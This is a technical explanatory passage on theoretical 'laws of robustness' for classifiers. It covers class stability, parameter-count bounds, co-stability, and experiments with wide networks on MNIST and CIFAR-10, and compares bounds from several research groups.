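Their main theorem limits how well stable classifiers can fit random labels. Give n inputs coin-toss labels, choose the classifier in a family that agrees with most of them, and subtract the share it gets wrong from the share it gets right. If the best classifier gets 75% right, the result is 0.5. The average result over many draws is essentially the family's Rademacher complexity. For N two-class classifiers that all have a class stability above S, with ln N ≥ n, it is at most a constant times the largest of

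- 1/√n,
- (1/S) · √(c · ln N / (nd)),
- 2 · e^(−dS²/(8c)).

The proof turns each classifier into a smooth function by taking the signed distance to the boundary, which Béthune and colleagues also used, dividing it by S/2 and cutting it off at −1 and +1. This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/S, so Bubeck and Sellke's argument applies to it. It differs from the classifier's label only at inputs closer than S/2 to the boundary. Isoperimetry makes these inputs rare, because the distance to the boundary is itself a smooth function with average S. For d = 784, c = 1 and S = 0.3, they make up at most 0.03% of all inputs.

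This leads to a law for classifiers whose training error is lower, by a fixed gap, than the lowest true error of any classifier in the family. With high probability, the class stability of such a classifier is at most of order √(ln N / (nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. Since ln N is roughly proportional to the number of parameters p, a classifier with about n parameters has a stability at most of order 1/√d. A stability that does not shrink as d grows requires about nd parameters.

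The assumption of a finite family is mild, because a computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits per parameter, ln N is about 22p. The theorem also assumes that the input space is connected and that one label's region includes its edge. Without these two assumptions, von Berg and colleagues prove a weaker law that requires only about n√d parameters. For MNIST, that is 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million.

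### Stable classifiers that memorize

High stability doesn't make a classifier useful. For the same normally distributed inputs of typical length 1 in 784 dimensions, a classifier that gives each label to half of the inputs has a class stability of at most 0.029, however large the classifier is. This limit comes from the same geometry that Shafahi and colleagues used on the sphere.

A much more stable classifier can still fit labels assigned by coin toss to 60,000 examples. It outputs +1 except within 0.5 of a training example labelled −1. New inputs are typically more than 1.2 from every training example, so its class stability is above 0.7. It has to store about 30,000 examples, or 24 million numbers, which is consistent with the law. But it outputs +1 for practically every new input. On a single isoperimetric distribution, class stability far above 1/√d is possible only for classifiers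 that, like this one, almost always output the same label.

The theory fits real classes more easily if each class has its own isoperimetric distribution, an extension that von Berg and colleagues say their framework allows. A stable classifier could then label nearly all cats "cat" and nearly all dogs "dog", and would need the extra parameters only to memorize mislabelled examples.

### Infinite families and co-stability

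Class stability is not enough for families with continuously varying parameters, because rounding a parameter may flip almost every label. For example, the classifiers with score w · tanh x for w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 have the same boundary, and so the same stability, but they give opposite labels at every x except 0.

Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the scores again. For a two-class score g, co-stability is the average of |g(x)|, and normalized co-stability is that average divided by the Lipschitz constant of g. Normalized co-stability is thus the average radius certified by the global bound, counting wrong answers too. It cannot exceed class stability, and rescaling g does not change it. They derive a similar law for normalized co-stability, again with about nd parameters.

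Their statement of this second law mistakenly allows the rounding of the parameters to be arbitrarily coarse, which would make the number of parameters irrelevant. The underlying theorem has another term that requires the rounding to be fine compared with the co-stability.

### Wider networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test the theory, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each, until the networks labelled at least 99% of the training images correctly. They estimated each image's distance to the boundary with several ℓ2 attacks at radii from 0.01 to 2.0, and counted an image as 2.0 away if every attack failed. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images.

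On CIFAR-10, class stability and normalized co-stability both rose with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed the same pattern but stayed around 50%. The results exclude the smallest eight-layer network because it had not reached 99% training accuracy after 400 passes through the data. The other networks had between about 1.2 and 36 million parameters, fewer than nd, which is 154 million. Class stability also rose with width in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

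Eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, since their stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest had needed only two. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width as expected. Training time can therefore change stability enough to reverse the trend, and networks trained to equal accuracy may differ in training time as well as size.

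These measurements fit the theory but do not test it closely. The law sets an upper limit on stability for classifiers that fit noise, but doesn't predict that stability will rise with model size below that limit. A closer test would add wrong labels and vary n and d as well as p. The measured distances also depend on the attacks used. The Lipschitz constants used for co-stability came from ECLipsE. If they are too low, as in the tests by Dölz and colleagues, normalized co-stability looks too high.

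Von Berg and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on normally distributed data in 784 dimensions. When the data had a small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off. With larger variances, and so a larger c, stability rose and then fell in the widest networks.

### Without isoperimetry

Nobody knows whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption and allow any distribution inside a ball of radius 1. Their first bound is of order gap · √(n/p), without the factor √d, and they conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit.

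However, this bound barely constrains smoothness. As Peter notes, Wu and colleagues also show that fitting below the noise level at all takes at least about n · gap² parameters. With that many, gap · √(n/p) is at most about 1, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound never requires a large Lipschitz constant. Von Berg and colleagues explain why some assumption about the distribution is necessary. Without one, this kind of argument gives new information only about Lipschitz constants below 2 divided by the diameter of the input space, and for this ball that threshold is 1.

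The second bound from Wu and colleagues applies to every function, however many parameters it has. A function that fits n noisy examples below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

gap · n^(1/d).

As the number of examples n grows, the examples in a fixed ball get closer together, so a function that fits their noise has to change over shorter distances between neighbours with different labels. If n grows faster than exponentially in the input dimension d, the function's Lipschitz constant cannot stay bounded, even for an infinitely large model.

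Wu and colleagues call this the curse of big data, but it has no practical effect in pixel space. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and doubling it would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many images. If the effective dimension is 15, it is about 2.1, and doubling it would still take 33,000 times as many. The bound also applies only to models that fit the noise, so more data can still help a model that doesn't.

### Large models that are not robust

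A lower bound on size does not guarantee that a model of that size will be smooth. Bombari et al., cited by both Peter and von Berg et al., compared two simplified kinds of network. One kind, which behaves like a very wide network during training, becomes robust once p reaches about nd. The other, a random features model, trains only its last layer and is not robust at any size.

Fitting the training data perfectly can reduce robustness on new inputs. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues prove that a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting the data exactly, can improve robust generalization even if every label is correct. The laws of robustness don't cover this case because they are about models that fit noise.

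Like an average Lipschitz constant, class stability can hide fragile inputs because it is an average. If half the images are 0.01 from the boundary and the other half are 0.59 from it, the class stability is 0.30. This split could not occur if the images came from a single isoperimetric distribution in many dimensions, since nearly all distances would be close to the average. It could occur with a mixture of distributions, for instance if one class lies much closer to the boundary than another. In a talk on an earlier version of the work, von Berg and colleagues listed the relation between class stability and robust error as an open question.
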